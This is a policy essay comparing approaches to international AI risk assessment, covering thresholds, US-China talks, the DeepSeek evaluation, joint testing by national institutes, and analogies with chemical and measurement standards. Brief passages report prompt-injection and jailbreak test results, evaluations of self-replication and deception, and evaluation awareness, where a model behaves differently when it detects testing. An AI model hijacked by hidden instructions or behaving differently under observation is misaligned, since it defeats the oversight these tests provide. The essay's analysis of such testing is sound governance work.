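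Any such limit also goes out of date. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to train an equally capable model by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need about a tenth as much in two years, far below a limit set at today's level. Miotti and Wasil would have states review the limit at least once a year, while the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest reviewing it as often as every couple of months. Developers can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, which a limit on training does not cover. These weaknesses are tolerable if crossing the limit only means registering a model, because a mistake then leads only to some extra paperwork, but they matter much more if crossing it means a ban.

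Capability thresholds come closest to what states care about, but they need the most measurement. Testers would have to agree on the tasks, the tools they give the model and the number of attempts, and then make sure the company had submitted its real model. Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2024 statement by AISI that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. They also report Righetti's point that a model can pass a test of some dangerous skill without being dangerous. Answering questions about biology, for example, is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon. This kind of agreement therefore depends more than any other on how often capability tests go wrong, and in which direction.

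### Who is asking for agreement now

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched on 22 September 2025, is probably the best-known demand for early agreement. Its signatories include over 50 organisations and more than 200 prominent people, among them former heads of state and Nobel Prize winners. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "clear and verifiable" limits that no AI system or developer may cross, with robust enforcement. That deadline is only weeks away, and the declaration that 22 countries adopted in September 2026 is much weaker than what the signatories wanted, because it does not commit those countries to any thresholds.

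The kind of measurement the Call assumes depends on the red line. Bengio and colleagues explain that a red line can refer to a use, an impact or a capability, and note doubts about whether states could agree on such limits or enforce them. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would limit a use. States could accept it without testing any model, although they would struggle to check compliance inside another country's military. A ban on models that can copy themselves to other computers would limit a capability, and states would need the kind of evaluation described in the last row of the table. Signatories can therefore easily agree that red lines should be "verifiable", but the work this commits them to varies greatly between red lines.

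On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies made a more cautious request in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development, according to Willison (2026), who counted 1,324 signatures a few days later. The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The day after the letter came out, the blogger thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both companies had endorsed it.

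*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the letter as a request for help in building the means to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, not a call to slow down immediately. The signatories thus assume that good enough tools do not exist yet, whereas the Call asks for verifiable limits within 15 months. To pace automated development, states would need to know how much of the research AI systems were doing and how much they were speeding it up. Companies could understate both, since most of that work happens on their own computers, where outsiders can see little of it.

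The support of so many people inside the companies is significant because they know the technology well and a slowdown could cost them money. But they gave up nothing by signing. Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would lose by slowing down alone. A company in that position can sincerely support a joint slowdown and still race until one is in place. An agreement between companies in one country would leave countries facing the same problem with each other, which is presumably why the signatories asked for an international effort.

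### Are rules without measurement empty?

Critics can reply that states should not sign agreements if they cannot check compliance. An honest state would be constrained by a rule that a dishonest one ignored, and the public might think a problem was under control when it was not. Findings from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI give this objection some support. The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument for AI and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured. Some have no means of measurement, and others track only inputs, such as money spent or staff trained. The Panel warns that without effective measurement, governance risks "becoming symbolic".

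Supporters of early agreement answer that states can use a first agreement to start and fund measurement. In the first stage, they might promise only to register frontier models, report incidents and contribute to a common testing budget. After a few years they would know who was building what and which failures were common, and would have trained people to test models. They could then set limits that would have been guesswork at the beginning. States have signed treaties on ozone and biological weapons before the science or the means of checking compliance was complete, though some of these treaties worked better than others.

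This reply is convincing about the first stage. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have all called for, and begun to introduce, measures that produce more evidence, such as safety evaluations, disclosures and incident reports. States could therefore agree to exchange material their own rules already produce. The reply also answers the objection fairly well for incident notices and process duties, because a state that complies loses little if another cheats.

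The view is much less convincing about the second stage, when states would have to tighten the rule. More information does not oblige them to do so, and a state that benefits from a loose rule can keep blocking a stricter one. National laws often let an agency make the change. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act gives the EU AI Office a role in revising the compute threshold. States share no comparable agency, and a yearly meeting to review a limit would give every member a new chance to refuse. A first agreement is more likely to lead to a second if it includes a date for revision, a budget for testing and a default rule that applies when members cannot agree.

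Delay also has drawbacks. At the launch of the Panel's report, Guterres warned that governments and the public lose influence over where AI leads as long as it develops without common rules, according to UN News. A modest agreement might at least get officials used to working together and give each state some evidence about whether the others keep their promises. In the earlier two-state example, each state had to be more than 75% sure that its partner would restrict before it would do so itself. A few years of honest incident reports should raise that confidence, but probably not by much. A government gives up far less by reporting an accident than by holding back its best model, so a state that reports accidents honestly might still break a promise to restrict.

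## The view that leading states should assess for themselves and deal directly

Companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading AI models, so a promise to hold back a dangerous model means little unless both governments keep it. People who hold the third view conclude that the two governments should test models with their own experts and negotiate directly, without waiting for a world body to settle what the evidence shows.

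Their case rests partly on which states can control AI development. Brazil or Kenya can ban an American model at home, but neither can stop anyone from training the next one. Donald Trump made a similar point in November 2026, when he portrayed the United States and China as the only leading players in "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI in general, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

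The case also rests on whose findings each government would believe. A president is unlikely to restrict one of his country's most valuable industries because of a UN finding that his own agencies dispute, and the United States voted against appointing the UN Panel's members. Two governments could also confidentially exchange sensitive results, such as the details of a hacking test, that neither would share with 190 others.

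The earlier two-state example partly supports this view, because two states can want the same restriction while disagreeing widely about the danger. American and Chinese testers would not have to reconcile their estimates as long as both were high enough to justify a deal. If one estimate were too low, a deal would be harder to reach, because neither government has much reason to accept the findings of the other's testers.

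### National technical means

Supporters can point to arms control, where rivals checked each other for decades without a neutral assessor. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences and agreed to check compliance by "national technical means", which are the satellites, radars and other sensors that each state controls itself. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them, and neither had to admit inspectors.

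This worked largely because the two sides chose limits that their satellites could check. A second agreement, signed the same day, froze the number of missile launchers, which analysts could count in photographs, but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which they could not.

Even clear satellite photographs did not always settle disputes about compliance. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow an early-warning radar. Moscow claimed it was for tracking objects in space and admitted the violation only in 1989. By then the two states had signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles that let each side's inspectors visit the other's sites.

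How much of this carries over to AI depends on what a state wants to check. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Models with published weights are the easiest to check, because a rival can download them and test them for as long as it likes. With a closed model, a rival sees only what the company's service returns, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its service in China. A rival would have to spy to assess a model that a company has not released.

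The United States can assess Chinese models more thoroughly than China can assess American ones. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so American testers can examine them directly, while the leading American companies keep theirs private, including those of GPT-6 Astra. China could remove this imbalance by closing its models too, but both sides would then have less evidence. The United States could remove it by offering access to its models, but it has little reason to do so while it believes it is ahead.

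### American testers

The main US testing body is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Later that year, it used this access to test models from both companies jointly with the UK's AISI.

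The centre also has its own tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the centre. The questions cover knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses, such as how to carry out a synthesis. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67% correctly. Even when a model identified a question as possibly dual-use, it usually answered.

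Scale has kept the test data private so that developers cannot train their models on the questions. This gives the US government more reason to trust the scores, but it makes them less useful in a negotiation because Chinese officials could not check the questions or the marking.

In August 2026, the White House completed a separate framework for testing the offensive hacking abilities of frontier models before their release, following an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, emphasises that participation is voluntary. American testing therefore depends on companies' consent, much as British testing does, although a company may find it harder to refuse its own government.

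### Chinese testers

China, by contrast, already requires some testing by law. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services able to influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The country's cybersecurity standards committee published a standard for these assessments in February 2024. A company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its staff check the model's answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The questions cover 31 risks, from discrimination to content that violates "core socialist values". Most of this testing concerns what a model may say, so a model could pass easily and still be very good at breaking into networks.

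Research institutes do more of the work on extreme risks. The state-supported Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* in July 2025. Its researchers tested Chinese and American models for seven dangers, including cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception, and self-replication. They sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones, where red means a developer should suspend development or deployment. No model reached red. Most were in yellow for persuading and manipulating people, and the researchers could not rule out yellow for most models on biological and chemical risks. None reached yellow for cyberattacks, though the models of late 2026 are far more capable than those tested.

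China's counterpart to the foreign AI institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which was formed in February 2025. It is a coalition of existing organisations, including the Shanghai laboratory, Tsinghua University and a research academy under the industry ministry. An American official who wants to compare test results may therefore need to deal with several bodies, and the regulator that decides whether a service can launch is not among those that know most about extreme risks.

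### The American test of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou whose cheap and capable R1 model had surprised American investors that January. CAISI compared them with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and others CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies and kept private.

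| What CAISI measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance |
| Hijacking of agents | Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions |
| Harmful requests with a common jailbreak | DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94%, and the American models with 8% |
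| Misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many |

CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission for the evaluation because the weights were public. In that respect the evaluation resembles national technical means. Other researchers can also repeat the parts that used public benchmarks. The security results agree with what DeepSeek's researchers had written in *Nature* two weeks earlier, that jailbreaks could make R1 produce dangerous content. But they rated the model's basic safety as moderate, about the same as an older OpenAI model's, and said it was much better with the filters DeepSeek uses on its own service. Those filters don't come with the downloaded weights, so they are absent both when evaluators test the downloaded model and when someone downloads it to misuse it.

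The politics made the findings easy for Beijing to reject. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the results as proof of American dominance and warned against relying on foreign AI. His department was publishing evidence against Chinese models while also restricting exports of the advanced chips that Chinese companies wanted. In February 2025, when several governments banned DeepSeek from official devices, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had already objected to stretching the idea of national security and politicising trade and technology.

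This does not make the numbers wrong. A Chinese official could accept all of them and draw a different conclusion, because a rule restricting models with strong hacking skills would have applied to the American models first. But the evaluators chose questions that mattered to Washington, such as whether buyers should prefer American products. If the two governments had meant to use the results in a negotiation, they would have needed to agree on the questions beforehand, and probably to have Chinese testers run the same tests on American models.

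### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments first held formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. Each side described its approach, and the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive". Later that year they agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. They then did not formally discuss AI risks for two years, according to the newsletter aisafetychina.

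When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to restart the talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argued for a modest exchange of technical practices that left out export controls and access to American models. They also wanted each side to send technical experts with its senior officials, which they thought would avoid the problems that had stalled the Geneva talks.

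Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led a first round in September, during trade negotiations. Xi then paid a state visit to Washington, and the two governments published matching accounts of their agreements. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange "by November 2026". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) has the same sentence with "AI" in place of "SI", and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". Both governments also promised a bilateral communication channel for incidents, but neither account defines an incident.

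The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. This disagreement is harmless, but governments that cannot agree on a name for the technology may find it harder to agree on what counts as a serious failure of it.

On 10 November Bessent went further than the September text, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese state media commentary, had proposed a related agenda. The two sides would first agree on what makes a risk "major" and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. They would then decide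 which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a side that fails to report. That agenda is more useful than an exchange of best practices, because each side could describe its best practices without changing what it does.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Back in Washington, Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails". According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said both leaders also wanted humans involved in any major military action, but the written statements do not include that understanding.

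| Subject | What officials announced | What has begun |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Regular exchanges, with the next in November 2026 | One round in September. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the second, but did not report that it had taken place |
| Incident channel | A direct line for serious incidents | An agreement to set it up, with no public definition of an incident |
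| Testing practices | An exchange that Bessent "expected" | Nothing confirmed |
| Military decisions | Humans involved in major military actions | A spoken understanding, with no stated way to monitor it |
| Joint guardrails | Trump's promise of 20 November | No published content or timetable |

The leaders are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) says the meeting will probably cover tariff cuts and the fate of the two countries' trade truce, so AI may get little time. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips through overseas data centres, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The safety talks have survived this dispute so far, but the same two officials oversee both these and the trade talks,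 and a breakdown in one could easily stop the other.

### What a hotline needs

The incident channel is the most concrete of these promises. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it could help if AI agents got into one country's sensitive infrastructure. He says it is unclear how the other country's government would show that it had not ordered an attack.

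An example shows why this is difficult. Suppose China finds agents from an American company inside its power grid, and thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. American officials call to say it was an accident. Suppose they would make that call after 90% of accidents, but also after 60% of attacks, because they lose little by lying on the phone. The call should then lower China's estimate of the chance that it was an attack only from 50% to 40%.

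Suppose they also send records of what the company told the agents to do. If they could produce convincing records after 80% of accidents but only 10% of attacks, receiving such records would lower the chance that the incident was an attack to about 11%. But Chinese experts would have to tell real records from forged ones, and the two sides would need to have agreed on what companies must record. So even two states that deal only with each other need some shared methods, at least for incidents.

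### What happens to everyone else

Other governments might have to accept rules based on evidence they cannot see. If Washington and Beijing decided privately that some class of model was too dangerous to publish, a developer in India or France could lose access to models it had built products on. Its government could not check the tests, and might reasonably suspect that the two states were protecting their lead.

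Supporters can reply that a bilateral deal binds only the two states that sign it, and that others gain from the restraint without giving anything up. This is a good answer for a promise about military decisions, but it works less well for Bessent's original aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, because criminals and foreign universities can both get published weights.

A better reply is that a deal between rivals can grow into a wider agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, and other states negotiated changes, including a commitment to pursue disarmament. Almost every state is now a member. However, the treaty requires inspections of the states without nuclear weapons but not of the five recognised nuclear powers, so other governments may not find the precedent very reassuring.

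The two rivals might also both play down the same risk. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a secret Soviet plant near Kyshtym and contaminated a large area. The Soviet government hid the accident. The CIA learned of it within a few years but also kept quiet, and the public found out only after a Soviet exile wrote about it in 1976. The CIA's reasons are disputed, but critics suspected that it did not want to alarm people about American nuclear plants. American and Chinese officials could similarly be tempted to keep quiet if they learned that both countries' best models were slipping out of their developers' control, since an announcement would hurt both industries.

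The usual answer is that rivals have a strong incentive to expose each other's flaws, and the DeepSeek evaluation shows that Washington readily publishes a Chinese company's weaknesses. I find this convincing for flaws that only one side has, but much less so for flaws that both sides share. For shared flaws, outside researchers, victims and leaks are a better safeguard than either government.

The two governments also differ over how much say other countries should have. Yuyuan Tantian's commentary calls for more countries to have a voice in the discussion. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote in September that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Beijing's position sounds more generous, although China would give up far less by listening to other countries than by showing them its test results.

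## The view that a network of national institutes is enough

A government that doubts whether the United States and China will tell it everything can turn to a wider group of testers. Supporters of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science think states do not need a single world laboratory if they can rely on the results of each other's institutes.

Supporters of this view argue partly that a network avoids duplicated work. AISI's Zero Energy network took months to build, and ten governments would gain little by each building one. If Britain tests network attacks, Singapore tests how models behave in Asian languages, and each accepts the other's findings, both learn more than they could alone. A small group of institutes can also start at once because they already have staff, whereas a world laboratory would need a treaty and a budget. Each government would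 still decide for itself what to do about a finding, so it would give up little by joining.

However, relying on another country's test results takes more than good relations. Before a Canadian minister acts on a British test, she needs to believe that the British testers were competent and that Canadian testers would have got roughly the same result.

### The members and the change of name

The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In late 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it took its present name and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The Network's new focus reflects "long-term priorities and pace of AI development", according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI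 measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

These reasons do not really explain why the network dropped the word "safety" from its name. The British and American institutes had already done the same, and the change probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. It also lowered expectations, since people might expect a network of safety institutes to say which models are too dangerous, while a measurement network only has to say how to test them. That may help members rely on each other, because governments that disagree about acceptable risk can still agree on how to measure it.

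In February 2026 the members published a list of practices they agreed on and questions they did not. They met again in Seoul in July, alongside a large machine learning conference. AISI reports that they compared testing tools and discussed the difficulties of evaluating agents. Singapore's institute contributed a paper on testing whole AI products rather than only the models inside them, and France's institute wrote about what to prioritise when money and access are limited.

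### What the first guidance covers

The Network (NAAIMES) completed its first guidance document in time for the Seoul meeting. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers tests graded by software, often with a second AI model as the judge. It is advice for independent evaluators who use existing benchmarks.

NAAIMES wants evaluators to write down why they are testing and exactly which ability they want to measure before choosing a benchmark. They should score every model by the same criteria, but they may vary the prompts and settings when measuring the best each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model can make another perform below its best.

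This freedom creates a risk that evaluators will tailor their prompts to the particular questions in the test. NAAIMES therefore recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for trying things out, and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% of the total for adjusting prompts and settings and the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. Evaluators should also keep full logs, report their margin of error, check a sample of the AI judge's marks against human ones, and record whether the model's safeguards were on.

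Institutes should also record which company supplied the model. Several companies may run the same model, and some save money by storing its numbers less precisely or limiting how much text it can take in. Two careful institutes could therefore test what they believe is the same model and get different scores. NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare early results with published ones and investigate any large gap.

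The document does not cover how to interpret results or build new tests, and it excludes red-teaming, human uplift studies and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. It also excludes agents, although NAAIMES says many of the same practices apply to them, so AISI's Zero Energy test and any test of whether a model can attack a network unaided would fall largely outside the agreed guidance. The members plan to work on agents next. The document does not oblige members to accept each other's results.

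### The joint testing exercises

The best evidence on whether states can test AI together comes from three exercises that the network's members ran between November 2024 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each member's role in all three and found no later published exercise.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
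| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore and United Kingdom |
| Other named participants | None | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Four unnamed models, two in each strand |
| Tasks | Academic knowledge, invented answers, languages | Up to 699 prompts per language on five kinds of harm | 156 agent tasks per language on fraud and data leaks; 119 hacking tasks |
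| Languages | Several, including Swahili and Yoruba | Ten | Nine, in the fraud and leaks strand |

The first exercise was a pilot test of a model whose weights Meta had published. The institutes learned from their early exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes", according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

In the second, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, while the other institutes translated prompts and judged the answers in their own languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human judges found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. An AI judge's verdicts on the same answers differed from the human ones in 18.9% of cases in Japanese,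 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The AI judge often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. A state that relied on the AI judge could therefore draw a different conclusion from the same answers than a state that relied on people.

Some prompts also meant different things in different countries. One tested whether the models would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian evaluators pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada, so a helpful answer there was not a failure.

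The third exercise moved on to testing agents. In the strand on fraud and data leaks, an agent passed if it refused a harmful request, ignored a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page, or safely completed an innocent task. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that average pass rates were about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. Two AI judges disagreed with the human judges in about 23% and 28% of cases.

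A higher pass rate did not always mean a safer model. Canada's evaluators found that hidden malicious instructions worked less well in Farsi than in English, which they attributed to the models being worse at following Farsi instructions. They expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as their capabilities improve. The Canadian and French sections of the report also give different overall English pass rates for the same model, 57% and 60%, without explaining the difference.

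Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests, changing one setting at a time to see which affected the results. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Model E solved about two-thirds of the tasks in one benchmark and about a tenth in the other. Doubling the amount of text the models could process on each task hardly helped. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from its lowest to its highest value cut Model E's average score on the easier benchmark by about 39% but barely changed Model F's. The report's closing recommendations swap the two models, and UK AISI's summary repeats the mistake, so a government that read only the summary would have been misinformed about both.

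Results also varied between attempts at the same task. For 45 of the 79 tasks on the easier benchmark, Model F succeeded on some of its ten attempts and failed on others. Faults in the test environment may also have lowered the scores. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. In one task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions named a file that did not exist.

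The exercises show that institutes from nine or ten jurisdictions can divide up a test and finish it. They provide much less evidence that one institute can rely on a result that another produced alone, because Singapore ran most of the language tests for everyone. Australia and Japan came closest to an independent check in the second exercise, when they repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on slightly different set-ups.

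### How states accept each other's chemical tests

Other fields have gone further. Since 1981, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, have accepted each other's safety tests on chemicals. The system is called Mutual Acceptance of Data, and it works in four steps:

1. Governments agree on detailed test guidelines, which specify such things as how many animals to use and at what doses.
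2. Laboratories follow common rules, known as Good Laboratory Practice. Each study needs a written plan, a named director, quality checks by people who are not running it, and an archive of the raw data.
3. Each government inspects its own laboratories and audits some of their studies. Inspectors from other countries periodically check how well it does this.
4. If a study meets these conditions, regulators in every participating country must accept its data and cannot demand a repeat.

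Governments introduced the laboratory rules after US officials discovered in the 1970s that Industrial Bio-Test, a large American testing company, had fabricated results. The rules required inspections and record-keeping, so that regulators no longer had to take a laboratory's word for its results.

Under the chemicals system, regulators have to accept another country's data, but they can draw their own conclusions from it. France can accept an American study of a pesticide and still ban a product the United States allows. A similar arrangement for AI would let governments share results without agreeing on how much risk to take. It could also save money. The OECD has estimated that the chemicals system saves governments and companies more than €300 million a year, mainly by avoiding repeated tests.

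### How measurement institutes compare results

National measurement institutes, which maintain each country's standards for units such as the kilogram, have a second system. Institutes from 38 countries signed a mutual recognition arrangement in 1999, and both the United States and China take part. To compare measurements of mass, for example:

1. One institute sends a stable weight to the others in turn.
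2. Each measures it without seeing the others' results, and reports a value and a margin of uncertainty.
3. The organisers calculate a reference value and publish how far each institute was from it.
4. Other institutes review its procedures and the accuracy it claims, and list the claims they accept in a public database.
5. The signatories then recognise its certificates for those measurements.

This requires only that the stated uncertainties can explain any differences between results. A common check is to divide the difference between two results by their combined uncertainty, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. A ratio above 1 suggests a real disagreement.

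Suppose two institutes each test an AI model on 156 tasks, drawn separately from the same large pool. One reports a 57% pass rate and the other 47%. Chance alone gives each result a margin of about 8 percentage points, so the combined uncertainty is about 11 points and the check gives 10 ÷ 11, or about 0.9. The institutes have not clearly disagreed, even though a rule requiring a 50% pass rate would allow the model in one country and ban it in the other. With 1,000 tasks each and the same pass rates, the combined uncertainty would be about 4.4 points and the check would give 2.3. The institutes would then know that the difference came from something other than chance, such as a different prompt or a faulty tool.

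### What AI testing still lacks

| Condition | Chemicals and measurement | AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Stable test object | A sample or weight changes little | A model on a company's servers may change between tests |
| Agreed methods | Detailed guidelines, or a set comparison procedure | Guidance on automated tests, but not yet on agents |
| Known uncertainty | Laboratories can estimate most sources of error | Chance error is easy to estimate, the effect of the set-up much harder |
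| Checks on the tester | Inspection or review by other institutes | No common system |
| Acceptance | A duty for chemicals, an arrangement for measurement | Neither |

The lack of a stable model to test is probably the easiest of these problems to solve. Institutes could install identical copies of a model with published weights and run them with the same software. For a closed model, they would need the developer to keep one version unchanged until every institute had finished testing, and that depends on the access the developer allows.

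Agreeing on methods is harder for AI than for chemicals because publishing an AI test can contaminate later results, whereas publishing a chemical test guideline doesn't change how the chemical behaves. The institutes could publish their procedure and exchange the questions in confidence, but they would then have to trust each other with the questions before they knew whether to trust each other's results. Evaluation awareness is a further problem, because a model that detects it is being tested may behave differently, which doesn't happen when institutes measure a weight.

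The institutes could still accept each other's results on simple tests. The Network could start with multiple-choice questions and published models, run a proper blind comparison, and publish how far each institute's results were from the others'. This would provide little evidence about dangerous agents, but it would show which institutes get reliable results and which need help.

### What the British and American institutes should share

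Mutual reliance also depends on what the best-informed institutes tell the others. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes asking whether each kind of information includes a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. If both answers are no, the paper recommends that the institutes share the information with the Network. If either is yes, they should withhold it, though they might still give it to a close ally. If the answer is unclear, they should decide case by case.

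Under this method, the two institutes would share their testing standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons about running an institute. They would decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods, forecasts, unfinished research, and evaluation results for released models. They would withhold evaluation results for unreleased models, access to those models, model weights, and reports of cyberattacks on AI companies.

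Thurnherr is cautious about sharing because a company whose secrets leaked through the Network might stop cooperating with the institutes, and because methods for drawing out a dangerous ability could help criminals do the same. She also thinks that institutes that share everything may end up using the same methods and making the same mistakes. She expects the categories to need frequent revision, for instance if the institutes gain legal power to demand information.

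The proposal protects the supply of evidence but weakens the case for the Network. Under a rule against releasing models that can attack a computer network unaided, the other members would most need the results for unreleased models, but Thurnherr would withhold those results. They would usually see results only after release, too late to stop it, and perhaps without the methods needed to check them. A reasonable compromise might be to share a summary of each result before release, without the technical details. This would at least warn the other governments, although they would have to take the summary on trust.

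### The objections

The most obvious objection is that China is not a member. Even if the ten members agreed completely, they would not learn what Chinese companies had yet to release, and Beijing would gain no reason to accept their findings. Supporters can reply that such systems often start small. The OECD opened its chemicals system to non-members in 1997, and countries including India, Brazil and South Africa have since joined. The measurement arrangement also shows that American and Chinese institutes can recognise each other's work. But a country loses little if its kilogram standard is slightly off, whereas a finding that a model is dangerous could cost one of its leading companies billions. The arrangement is therefore better evidence that the two countries could agree on methods than that they would accept each other's findings.

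Kenya is the Network's only African member, and India is not a member. These gaps affect the quality of the evidence as well as its fairness. In the third exercise, the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the institutes had no Indian member to help check the first two. Kenya's role grew from marking answers in the second exercise to writing ten new fraud tasks in the third, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model in any of the exercises. They found no such record for Canada either, so national wealth does not fully explain the division of work. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead part of an exercise, which the Network could arrange without waiting for new members.

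The last objection is that everything the Network does is voluntary. The United States helped lead the pilot but took no part in the third exercise, although the testers used its version of one of the hacking benchmarks. Supporters can fairly point out that the measurement arrangement is not a binding treaty either. It lasts because exporters benefit when foreign buyers accept their certificates. AI companies could benefit in a similar way from passing one test instead of ten, but only if several governments require tests. The European Union may be the best place to start. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for valid and reproducible evaluations, so a company that has done them for the EU would have good reason to ask the British or South Korean government to accept the same results.

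## The view that assessment is shared only if every state can check it

People who hold the most demanding of the five views say that circulating evidence is not enough to make it shared, because a few rich states produced it, about products that their own companies sell, and everyone else has to take it on trust. Suppose British and South Korean regulators accept tests that a company ran for the European Union. A health minister in Ethiopia can read the report, but she cannot repeat the tests or find out how the model would answer a patient who writes in Tigrinya.

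This argument underlies many requests for capacity-building at the UN, including those of the Group of 77 and China. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on capacity-building. At the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, Mohamed al-Menfi, who heads Libya's Presidential Council, asked for African states to have a larger role in designing AI rules, according to iTnews' *UN chief warns AI outpacing oversight*. Some rich countries agree with part of the argument. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron of France told the General Assembly in September that states must "build the capacity to audit these models" instead of depending on a few private actors.

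Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) describes the aim as moving developing countries "from being the object of assessment to a joint builder". China has less at stake in this than the countries it speaks alongside, because it already has its own models and testers.

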